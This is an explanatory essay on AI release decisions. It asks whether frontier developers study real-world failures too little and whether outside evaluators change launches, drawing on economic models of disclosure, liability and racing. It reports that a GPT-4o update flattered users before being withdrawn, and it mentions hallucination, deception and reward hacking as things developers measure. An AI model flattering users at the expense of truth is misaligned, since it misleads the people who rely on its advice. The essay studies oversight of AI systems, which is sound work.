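# Do frontier AI developers learn too little about real-world failures, and do outside evaluators change release decisions?

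## How a model reaches release, and what the two claims say

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. These models are general-purpose, so the same model can draft a letter, write software, answer a medical question or operate a web browser. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as frontier if it trails the best by no more than one year on a broad set of benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models.

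People use these models in so many ways that nobody can list in advance everything that may go wrong. A real-world failure mode is a recurring way in which a model causes harm or breaks down in actual use, whether or not anyone meant harm. Examples include a chatbot that invents a drug dose for a parent and a model that helps a criminal break into a computer network. The developer decides how much effort to put into finding such failures, whether to release the model (make it available outside the company), and which safeguards to use, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access.

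Two claims about release decisions recur in the debate over AI safety. One is that companies' incentives lead them to learn less about failures than would be best for society. The other is that outside evaluators can change what companies release, when they release it, and with what safeguards. Judging either claim requires knowing what happens between training and launch.

### From training to launch

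OpenAI described its release process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* in May 2025, shortly after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the update flattered users. The account covers one company at one date, and OpenAI wrote it after a public embarrassment, but it is still useful because it separates the checks that could stop a launch from those that could not.

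Staff start with a base model trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight on each affects how the finished model behaves. To update an existing model, OpenAI tests many small changes separately and then merges them into one candidate, which can behave in ways that did not appear when the changes were tested separately.

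OpenAI then ran the candidate through these checks:

- Offline evaluations, in which the model answers fixed sets of questions and no users take part. They measure mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and OpenAI treats the scores as a stand-in for how useful people will find the model.
- Hands-on checks by experts. Experienced model designers spend time talking with the candidate, looking for problems that automated tests miss. Inside the company these go by the name of "vibe checks".
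- Safety evaluations, which could block a launch. For a model that may be at the frontier, staff also check whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.
- Red teaming, for frontier models and risky new product features: people inside and outside the company attack the model on purpose to see what they can make it do.
- A small A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the company compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

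Everything on this list before the A/B test is strictly pre-release evaluation. The A/B test is a borderline case because a few real users already have the model, though they can report little beyond a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For big launches, the developer also publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

Outside testers can examine a model at several points before release. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) records that more than 100 external red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested successive snapshots of GPT-4o for several months before its launch. OpenAI told a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that outside testers of o3, a later model, received both early versions and the final launch candidates. A developer has time to retrain the model if testers find a problem in an early version, but once they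 are testing a launch candidate, its options are mostly to delay the release, add a filter or go ahead.

Only some bad test results could stop a release. In May 2025 the blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, and OpenAI listed its tests of answers about suicide and health under the same heading. It also measured hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest, had no launch test. OpenAI promised to change this and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking, even when the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a rough measure or an expert's impression.

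Someone then has to weigh the results and decide whether to release the model. It can be hard for outsiders to establish who decides and what would lead them to refuse. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that the leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear decision authority.

Post-release monitoring is the study of how a model behaves, and what effects it has, once people use it. In its G7 submission, OpenAI lists automated misuse detection, user feedback and incident reports among the things it relies on after release, and says that important findings can lead to changes in the model or its filters. Models can also pose risks before release, because a developer's own staff and systems may use a model before it is released or without it ever being released. For this reason, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models,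 argued in January 2025 that testing before public release is an inadequate framework for managing risk. Internal use is therefore outside the release decision, but it is still relevant to the question of what a company should know.

### Failures that tests find, and failures that only use reveals

The system card for o3 describes a failure that OpenAI's testing found before release. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 had a hallucination rate of 0.33, against 0.16 for the earlier model o1. It also gave more correct answers (0.59 against 0.47), because it made more claims overall. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet understand the cause, published the numbers and released the model.

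Other failures depend on how people use a model after release. In its May 2025 account, OpenAI wrote that many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Flattery does more damage in those conversations than in a request to polish a cover letter. A test set built before this use became common would probably have contained few such conversations, and a short trial that counts approving clicks may even reward flattery. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that the most dangerous methods of attack may also be discovered only after release, when many different adversaries try the system.

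Some failures reach the public even though a test could have found them before release, had anyone run it. GPT-4o's flattery belongs at least partly in this group, since the fault was known and measurable but no launch test covered it. When a failure becomes public, the first thing to establish is whether a test could have found it, because only then does it suggest that the company tested too little. A failure that no test could have found bears on how much the company spends on monitoring the model after release, which has a separate budget and often a separate team.

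### Who the outside evaluators are

An external evaluator is a person or organization outside the company that tests its models or checks its safety claims. These evaluators are in very different positions.

A *contracted tester* works at the developer's invitation, usually for a few weeks before a launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work. Outside laboratories run their own tests of abilities such as hacking; reviewers check the company's methods without repeating its experiments; and specialists such as biologists try the model on tasks from their field and score how much it helps. OpenAI offers all of them payment, which some decline, and says no payment depends on the result. The testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they publish.

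A *government institute* does similar testing with public money and, in some fields, classified knowledge. The two main ones, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements. Their testing sometimes continues after launch. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), it also attacked the released system and found two security flaws.

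An *auditor* checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard. This may include testing a model, but also reviewing records of who approved a launch or how the company protects its systems from theft. People use the term loosely. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), two experts described evaluation as part of auditing and two described auditing as part of evaluation. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for checks based on deep access to non-public information, and few outside checks of AI companies come close to that yet. METR's (2026) review of an Anthropic risk report goes some way toward this. METR examined the company's argument about the dangers of automating AI research, without testing a model, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

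An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company for a period, with access to non-public material. The arrangement is new. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that in the autumn of 2026 six METR employees had desks and hardware at Anthropic, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. In November, OpenAI announced "embedded assessors" from four organisations. Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that these assessors had far narrower access than an employee, so the terms of "embedded" access differ considerably between the two companies.

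Last, an *independent researcher without special access* studies what any customer can use. Academics, journalists and campaign groups do this, sometimes without the developer's knowledge. They choose their own questions and need nobody's approval to publish. But they can't study a model until it is released, so they can hardly affect that first release, only what the company does with the model afterwards and how it handles the next one.

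These are roles, and one organisation may fill several. METR has tested OpenAI's models before launch, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and sent staff to work inside Anthropic. What an evaluator can find out, and whom it can tell, depends more on the particular engagement than on which organisation it is.

### The under-investment claim

The claim is that frontier developers' incentives lead them to devote less money, staff time and computing power to learning about real-world failure modes, and to accept less delay for it, than would be best once harm to everyone is counted.

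People who agree that companies do too little often measure "too little" against different benchmarks. Some mean less than society would want. Others mean less than the company's own interest warrants, as when managers chasing the next launch skip a study that would have prevented a costly scandal. Still others mean less than the company spends on making its models more capable.

Invented figures show how these three comparisons can give different answers. Suppose a study of some failure would cost $1 million, save the company $400,000 in lost customers and legal claims, and spare users and bystanders $3 million of harm. A company that follows its own interest will not pay for the study, although society would gain from it. The company would be under-investing by society's benchmark but making a sound business decision by its own. If the study would instead save the company $2 million and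 managers still skipped it, they would be failing their shareholders too. Neither conclusion depends on whether the company spends ten or a hundred times as much on capability as on studying failures. That ratio is the easiest of the three to measure, but it cannot show on its own that the company spends too little on studying failures.

Here, "too little" means less than would be best for society. This is the benchmark that gives outsiders a reason to step in, because a company that merely neglects its own interest can gain by correcting itself. It is also the hardest to observe. Nobody knows how much research into AI failures would be best for society, so the evidence has to be indirect.

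The claim that developers learn too little about failures would be stronger if the harm fell largely on people who cannot make the company pay for it. It would also be stronger if there were a record of staff proposing cheap, feasible studies that managers refused, or of outsiders with small budgets quickly finding serious failures that the developer had not looked for. The claim would be weaker if developers turned out to bear most of the cost of failures themselves, through lawsuits and lost business, or if further searching found little. A single missed failure proves almost nothing, because even the best amount of testing would miss some. A case like o3's hallucinations does not count either way, because the company knew about the problem and released the model anyway. That case concerns how the company acts on what it knows, rather than how much it tries to learn.

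Why developers learn too little also matters. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons companies' internal evaluations fall short: developers have limited ability to foresee how their systems will cause harm outside the company, and their incentives discourage caution. Only the incentives bear on the claim, since even a company with perfect motives would be unaware of many harms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has also questioned OpenAI's motives, in a lawsuit alleging an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest the allegation, which concerns safety in general more than what the company chose to find out.

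### The influence claim

The claim about external evaluators is that they can change a company's release decision, which covers whether to release a model, when, to whom, and with what safeguards. The claim requires counterfactual influence, meaning a change that would not have happened without the evaluators. Most published evidence does not establish this.

Showing that outside evaluators find problems is fairly easy. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by UK AISI and CAISI identified safety issues, which developers then fixed before release. To show that outsiders influenced a release, one would also need to know whether the company's own staff had already found the same problem or would have found it in time, and whether the outside finding changed the release. The best evidence would be a dated record of the plan before the finding, the finding itself, and the decision after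 it, but companies rarely publish the plan. OpenAI says that outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, but the clearest change it describes is that reviewers' advice altered how it ran a safety experiment for its openly downloadable gpt-oss models. A better experiment may lead to better decisions, but it does not show that OpenAI changed what it released.

Repeated cases in which outsiders reported serious problems and the release went ahead as planned would count against the claim that outside evaluators change release decisions. So would cases in which the developer had already scheduled every apparent concession. The 16 experts whom the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed in early 2024 gave some support to this doubt, reporting that evaluations may not always lead to meaningful changes in release decisions. However, a record with no visible changes is hard to interpret,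 because a developer that expects outside scrutiny may fix problems before the evaluator arrives, leaving no visible sign of the evaluator's effect.

The claim that outside evaluators "can" change a release is also easy to prove, because one well-documented case would be enough. A government deciding whether to require outside evaluators would want to know how often they change releases, and finding that out requires observing decisions across many launches. Transluce, one of the four organisations now working with OpenAI, plans to study in 2027 how the company uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for the public, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

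## Economic models of why a company may choose to know too little

The economics of product safety starts from a case where no outside intervention is needed. If a company and its customers both know how much harm a product will cause, and nobody else can get hurt, customers pay less for a dangerous product and the company profits by spending the socially best amount on safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked how far AI companies are from this ideal. They argued that a company's commercial reasons for caution come from the market, liability law and regulation, and that these appear weaker in AI than in other industries. There was little AI-specific regulation in 2019, and they expected it to be hard to get right because regulators would need to understand the technology in detail and companies could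 move abroad.

Their argument covers safety work in general. The case that companies learn too little about failures in particular rests on five premises, all of which could hold even for a careful company: other people suffer part of the harm, buyers cannot see how safe a model is, rivals benefit from published findings, testing delays a release while competitors move ahead, and a bad result can reduce sales or lead to a lawsuit.

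### When other people suffer the harm

In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault. Askell and colleagues point out that a crash could have injured pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in the purchase. They expect AI to harm outsiders in the same way. When a court buys software to assess the risk of releasing people before trial, the software's biases harm the accused rather than the court. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to attribute to one company. Others would fall on future generations, who cannot penalise the companies responsible.

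An invented example shows how this affects the value of a test. Suppose a company expects a profit of 15 (in millions of dollars, say) from releasing a model. There is a 10 percent chance that the model has a defect that would cause harm of 100. The company would bear 20 of this, through lost customers and legal claims, and other people would bear 80. A perfect test would reveal the defect before release, and the company could then repair it for 8.

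If the company releases without testing, its expected payoff is 15 − (0.1 × 20) = 13, while society's, which counts everyone's harm, is 15 − (0.1 × 100) = 5. If the company tests first, it pays 8 for repairs in the one case in ten that needs them, so both payoffs become 15 − (0.1 × 8) = 14.2. Before the cost of the test, testing is worth 1.2 to the company and 9.2 to society. The company will therefore not run a test that costs between 1.2 and 9.2, even though society would benefit from it.

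The gap of 8 equals the expected harm to other people, 0.1 × 80. This company would repair any defect it knew about, since 8 is less than 20, and it would pay for a cheap enough test. It stops looking for defects too early because most of the harm it might prevent would happen to other people.

### What buyers and rivals can see

Losing customers is part of the harm that a company itself bears from a fault, but customers can only leave over faults they notice. Askell and colleagues compare AI models to aviation software, whose safety consumers cannot directly judge. If buyers cannot tell a well-tested model from a poorly tested one, they will not pay more for it. They can wait to see which models cause accidents, but by then people have already been harmed, some of them irreversibly.

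Developers have trouble seeing the risk too, because neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can try every possible input. An overconfident company might put the chance of a defect at 1 percent when it is really 10 percent. In the example, the test would then seem to be worth only 0.12 to the company. This mistake further weakens the company's incentive to test, because it underestimates even the part of the harm it would have to pay for.

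Rivals can use whatever a company publishes about failures. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that frontier developers do too little safety research partly because it has high up-front costs and large benefits that go to others. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund the research.) Suppose in the example that a rival's model has the same defect. If the company publishes its result and the rival also repairs its model, the test is worth 18.4 to society but still only 1.2 to the company, or less if the rival uses the repaired model to win customers. Keeping the result secret would protect the company's lead but leave the rival's users at risk.

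### Why a right to silence can lead to more testing

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) examines whether a natural remedy, a law requiring companies to publish what they know, could leave them knowing less.

In the model, many companies each sell a different product. Each product has an expected harm, h, which its maker does not know at first but can learn by paying for a test. The test costs some companies more than others. Buyers know how harm varies across products, but not the harm from a particular product, what its test costs, or whether the company ran it. They buy if the product is worth at least its price plus the harm they expect. A company that has learned h can prove it to buyers. In the first version of the model, companies pay no compensation for harm.

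Suppose disclosure is mandatory, so that a company that tests must publish the result. Buyers then correctly infer that a silent company has not tested, and they expect average harm, E(h), from its product. If π(h) is the company's profit when buyers expect harm h, a test is worth

E[π(h)] − π(E(h)),

the average profit with the result known, less the profit when buyers assume the average. This is positive, because a company that knows its risk can set its price to suit. It is usually less than the test is worth to society, since buyers keep part of the benefit of better information. When demand follows a straight line, it is exactly half.

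Now suppose that companies may stay silent about their test results. They publish good results and hide bad ones. Buyers know this, but they can't tell a company that is hiding a bad result from one that never tested. They therefore expect silent companies' products to be more harmful than average, but less harmful than the products with the worst results. A company with a very bad result therefore does better by staying silent.

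This makes a test more valuable for two reasons. A bad result no longer hurts the company, because it can sell its product as if it had never tested. Buyers are also now suspicious of a company that really has not tested, which makes not testing less profitable. As a result, more companies test, and more good results reach the public.

Polinsky and Shavell give an example in which this change makes society better off. Nine in ten buyers value a product at 5, and the tenth values it at 7. The harm is 4 with probability 0.25 and 6 with probability 0.75. Production is free, and testing costs 0.2 for half the companies and 1 for the rest.

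Under mandatory disclosure, buyers expect harm of 5.5 from an untested product. Only the keen buyers purchase it, at a price of 1.5, and the company earns 0.15 per potential customer. If a test shows harm of 4, the company can sell to everyone at a price of 1 and earns 1 per potential customer. If it shows 6, the company sells only to the keen buyers and earns 0.1. On average, the company earns 0.325 with a test, which is 0.175 more than without one. Because the test costs 0.2, the company does not test.

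When companies may withhold test results, buyers expect harm of 5.71 from a product with no disclosed result, and its maker earns 0.129. A company that tests still earns 1 if the result is good, but if the result is bad, it discloses nothing and earns 0.129. The test is now worth 0.218, so the companies that can test for 0.2 do so. Social welfare rises from 0.15 to 0.163, although three quarters of the companies that test hide a bad result.

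The ranking reverses if the harm is 4 with probability 0.8. The same companies then test under both rules, and mandatory disclosure is better (0.79 against 0.70) because buyers also learn the bad results. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which rule is better.

Whether liability changes this depends on the type. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. In the model, every company takes the required care, so none pays, buyers still bear the harm, and mandatory disclosure can still discourage testing. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm however careful it was. Buyers expect full compensation, so the risk doesn't affect what they will pay, and the company loses nothing by publishing a bad result. Mandatory and voluntary disclosure then lead to the same amount of testing. The company still has a reason to test,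 because it now bears the cost of the harm and can set its price accordingly. If customers can reduce the harm by using the product carefully, and the law denies compensation to those who don't, the company gains by publishing a bad result.

In this economic model, all the harm falls on buyers, a test result affects only who buys and at what price, and companies never use the result to repair the product. Frontier AI differs because it can also harm people who didn't buy it, and developers can repair faults that tests reveal. If someone carries out a cyberattack with an AI model, a good test result that the developer published does little for the victim, and a bad result that it hid helps the victim only if the developer then repaired the fault.

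In the earlier invented example with harm to outsiders and a repair, suppose the company must announce any defect it finds and loses 5 in sales when it does. Finding a defect then costs it 13 instead of 8, and the value of the test to the company falls from 1.2 to 0.7. If the company bore only 10 percent of the harm, it would refuse even a free test, because an unknown defect would cost it 10 and a known one 13.

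| | Company expects without the test | Company expects with the test | Value of the test to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears 20% of the harm | 13 | 14.2 | 1.2 |
| Bears 20%, and announcing a defect costs 5 | 13 | 13.7 | 0.7 |
| Bears 10%, and announcing a defect costs 5 | 14 | 13.7 | −0.3 |
| Bears all of the harm | 5 | 14.2 | 9.2 |

The test is worth 9.2 to society in every row, as long as the company's lost sales go to its rivals. When the company bears all the harm, it also gains 9.2 from the test, so the problem disappears.

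A government could avoid the trade-off by requiring the tests as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough to do this well. US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, for instance, but not for a heavier one. An AI model has far more possible uses than a bicycle, so a list of required tests would probably leave larger gaps.

### Testing in a race

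Testing also delays release, whether or not it finds a defect. In the invented example, a free test would be worth nothing to the company if the delay cost it 1.2 in sales, or 8 percent of the profit from release. Society may lose much less from the delay, because some customers will buy from a rival in the meantime.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when every competitor faces this pressure. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e (enmity) is 0 if the team does not mind who wins and 1 if it finds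 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, so the team's expected gain is εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI is now riskier in that case, so its expected loss is ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if μ/(en) is above 1.

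With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, they take full precautions and the risk is zero. Knowledge of capabilities increases the risk in this model. If each of two hostile teams knows its own strength, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak compensates by cutting safety.

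That last result concerns what teams know about their strength, not what they know about how their systems fail. The teams in this model know exactly how dangerous their shortcuts are. The model explains why a company in a race would cut precautions, which might include pre-release testing, but it does not describe a company that avoids learning about the dangers of its systems.

It also assumes that the race has a single endpoint and a large reward for reaching it first. Askell and colleagues note that late entrants to a market can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If so, speed is worth less and companies have less reason to cut safety. Drug companies also gain from speed, but they do not race to the bottom in the same way. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability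 and market forces already make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

Newer models differ on whether greater danger would slow a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe would hit both competitors whichever of them caused it, so it doesn't affect either one's decision, and they keep racing however large it is. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep racing if the risk is low but not if it is high. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a competitor's interest, because it makes opponents more likely to race and its benefits may be smaller than they look.

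Behavioural evidence is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a stylised race in which unsafe development was faster. They responded to what their opponent had done, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The players were not running companies, but the result suggests that the pressure to skip tests may be strongest for a developer trying to catch up.

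Frontier developers have further reasons to find safety work expensive. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that must divide its chips between serving customers, building stronger models and safety research. Gan quotes Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool" and states that demand for it has historically exceeded capacity. Chip time spent studying failures could therefore have gone to customers or stronger models, even when the company has already paid for the chips. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also warns that much of its infrastructure cost is fixed while most of its revenue depends on usage. If a release is delayed, the company still pays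 those fixed costs while the new model earns nothing. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company will slow its development only if the whole industry does. This is one commentator's reading, but a company in a race would behave that way.

### What gives companies reasons to look

Companies do study failures, and they have commercial reasons to. The most obvious is reputation, since a developer that expects to sell models for years has a lot to lose from a scandal. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes this risk in a model of a development race. In each round, companies share the market in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe company may be found out, in which case it earns nothing. If an unsafe company moves twice as fast as its safe rival, it gets two thirds of the market instead of half. Leaving aside accidents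 and the final prize, cutting corners then earns more on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 25 percent.

A developer partly controls the chance that its failures are exposed. Some failures become public whatever it does, but others stay hidden unless someone looks for them, so a developer that neither tests nor publishes makes exposure less likely. Outside testers could raise that chance, which may change the decision not to look. Trout also reports that reputation works less well as competition increases. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could harm the whole industry's reputation. Developers therefore have a reason to cooperate on safety, but each bears only part of the damage it does to the industry's reputation.

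Business customers are more demanding than the public. A firm that uses a model to write software sees the errors in its own work, can compare suppliers, and can switch to another one. Trout notes that in the standard economic models, where expected harm lowers what buyers will pay, the market can largely replace liability as a reason to make products safe. Under-investment is least likely for failures that customers can see in this way. But the same firm has little reason to pay for research into whether strangers could use the model to design a weapon.

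Knowing about failures also helps a company build a better product. Suppose that, in the invented example, a repaired model brings in an extra 10 in sales because it is more reliable. The test is then worth 2.2 to the company, which will pay for more testing than before. But if those sales reflect a real benefit to users, the test's value to society also rises, to 10.2, and the gap between the two values is still 8. The prospect of more sales also gives the company no reason to look for faults that users like, such as flattery.

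Lawsuits can close the gap directly by making the company bear more of the harm, but only if victims know that a model harmed them, prove it, and identify the company responsible. Trout thinks developers are unlikely to be liable for various harms that arise when many AI systems interact, because the cause is so hard to establish. The type of liability also matters. If developers are liable only when they fail to take reasonable care, a developer may escape liability for a failure that nobody else in the industry tests for. A developer that found the failure and released the model anyway would be in a worse position. Polinsky and Shavell mention litigation over whether companies had failed to disclose the risks of drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco.

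Even under strict liability, a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose the company in the example is liable for all the harm but has assets of only 20. It would go bankrupt after paying 20, so the test would still be worth only 1.2 to it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of this effect.

Using mid-2025 figures, Trout asked which developers could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers will cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Many of the start-ups would probably have gone bankrupt, though Anthropic might have survived if its investors had stayed calm, and OpenAI's position was unclear. These figures are already out of date. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by October 2026. It also had commitments of roughly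 $800 billion for computing power, so not all of that money was free to pay victims. The worst disasters that developers warn about would cost far more than any of them owns. Trout had expected limited assets to be the main problem but concluded that they were not. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and thinks the race for market share and the spillovers from safety research matter more.

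Insurance could extend the reach of liability. An insurer that charges more for riskier models makes the developer pay for future accidents in advance, and it can refuse to cover a company that has not tested its models. But insurance also shifts losses away from the developer, which gives the developer less reason to be careful. Whether insurance helps depends on how well the insurer can judge the risk. Trout describes some insurers who raised safety standards and others who encouraged clients to comply only on paper or hide information. Car insurers in the United States jointly fund an institute that rates vehicles for crash safety, a kind of shared research that individual companies tend to neglect.

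Developers' existing insurance policies probably cover most of the failures that have occurred so far, such as false statements and copyright violations, although insurers have begun to exclude AI from some contracts. They are less likely to cover catastrophes, because standard policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit how much the insurer pays on a single claim. Trout thinks governments would have to require insurance against catastrophes before it could do much good. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic expects it could face lawsuits over harm from its models and may not be able to insure itself adequately.

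These pressures all work best when a failure is visible, can be traced to one company, and hurts that company's own customers. A coding tool that deletes a client's database meets all three conditions. When a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital may never learn which model it was, or that a model was involved. Harm that builds up slowly across millions of conversations may not look like an incident to anyone. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing covers risks to the rest of society only briefly. This imbalance is consistent with the theory that a company looks hardest at harm that would cost it money, but it is weak evidence of what Anthropic studies, because such a filing exists to warn investors.

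The size of the problem depends on numbers that the models assume rather than measure. In the invented example, the gap is 8 because other people bear 80 of the harm. If they bore 10, the gap would be 1, and few tests would fall into it. Theory also does not always predict that companies do too little. In another of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, a test is worth 0.22 to the company and only 0.18 to society, because knowing the risk helps the company get more money from its keenest buyers. Trout cites research in which companies with similar products spend too much on safety to take customers from each other. Both exceptions concern harm to a company's own customers. For harm to strangers, theory more clearly predicts too little testing, but estimating the shortfall would require knowing how likely an undiscovered failure is, how much of the harm the company would pay for, and how much testing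 would cost.

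## What developers study: research counts and resources

Economic theory predicts that companies will study the failures their customers notice more than those that hurt other people. Their published research is one place to look for this pattern. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted the generative AI papers published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Of the 9,439 papers, 1,178 dealt with safety and reliability. Strauss and colleagues concluded that the companies "severely neglect" risks that arise once people are using a model.

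### How the count works

Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research, where the team searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex has nothing from Anthropic and its coverage of OpenAI is patchy, so the team added papers and research posts from the two companies' websites. The team left out system cards, where developers report many of their own safety tests, so a result like o3's hallucination rate would not count as research.

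The team first searched for safety papers using words such as "bias", "risk" and "robustness", which appeared in about half the papers. An OpenAI language model then checked these papers and rejected about two thirds. A model also put each remaining paper into one of eight categories, such as alignment (making a model behave as people intend), testing, or risks after release. Because a paper could have only one category, several papers on sycophancy ended up under alignment. The dataset is also missing some papers, including the main version of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations.

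AI papers often have dozens of authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues used fractional authorship. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper. Counted this way, the companies produced 1,527 generative AI papers and the universities 3,578.

Finally, the team searched all these papers, including those not about safety, for words linked to eight kinds of use or harm. For misinformation, the words were "misinformation", "disinformation", "spam" and "phishing". For effects on behaviour, they included "sycophancy", "addictive", "persuasion" and "reward hacking" (when a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted). The searches found 67 company papers, or 4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers, and 217 university papers, or 6 percent of the universities'. The table gives the adjusted counts and percentages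 calculated from the two totals.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Share of company papers | Share of university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy (hallucinations, coding errors) | 24 | 28 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Effects on behaviour | 6 | 16 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
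| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

### Whether the companies neglect these subjects

The universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies overall, so the raw counts exaggerate the difference. At the universities' rate, the companies would have published about 23 papers on misinformation instead of 8, and about 7 on effects on behaviour instead of 6. The companies seem to lag on misinformation and medicine, but universities, which don't sell models, pay just as little attention to persuasion and flattery. Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

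Accuracy shows the opposite pattern, with companies giving it about twice the share of their papers that universities do. The theory would predict this, since customers soon notice inaccuracies. The accuracy papers also make the two groups look more alike. Without them, the companies' share falls to about 3 percent, while the universities' stays above 5 percent. These comparisons rest on very few papers, so one productive team could change them.

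The 4 percent figure is also weak evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, which wrote 64 and 62 of the 1,527 company papers. Google DeepMind, which in this dataset includes Google's other research, wrote 969, and Microsoft wrote 369. OpenAI and Anthropic could study everyday harms much more or much less than average without changing the overall figure much.

Keyword searches include irrelevant papers and miss relevant ones. The language model classed only 18 percent of the finance papers and 26 percent of the medical papers as safety research, so most of them are probably about applying AI in those fields. The medical terms that Strauss and colleagues list are "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", and a study of the advice chatbots give people about their symptoms could easily use none of these in its title or abstract.

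Safety papers make up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'. The study defines safety broadly, which weakens this as evidence against neglect. Its alignment category includes work to make a model functional and helpful, which a company would pay for anyway because it improves the product. The companies' safety research is mostly on alignment and testing, whereas research on bias comes mostly from universities. Strauss and colleagues also asked two language models how much of the testing research dealt substantially with AI in actual use. The models' estimates were between 15 and 35 percent, with a similar split for companies and universities, although both models left many papers unclassified.

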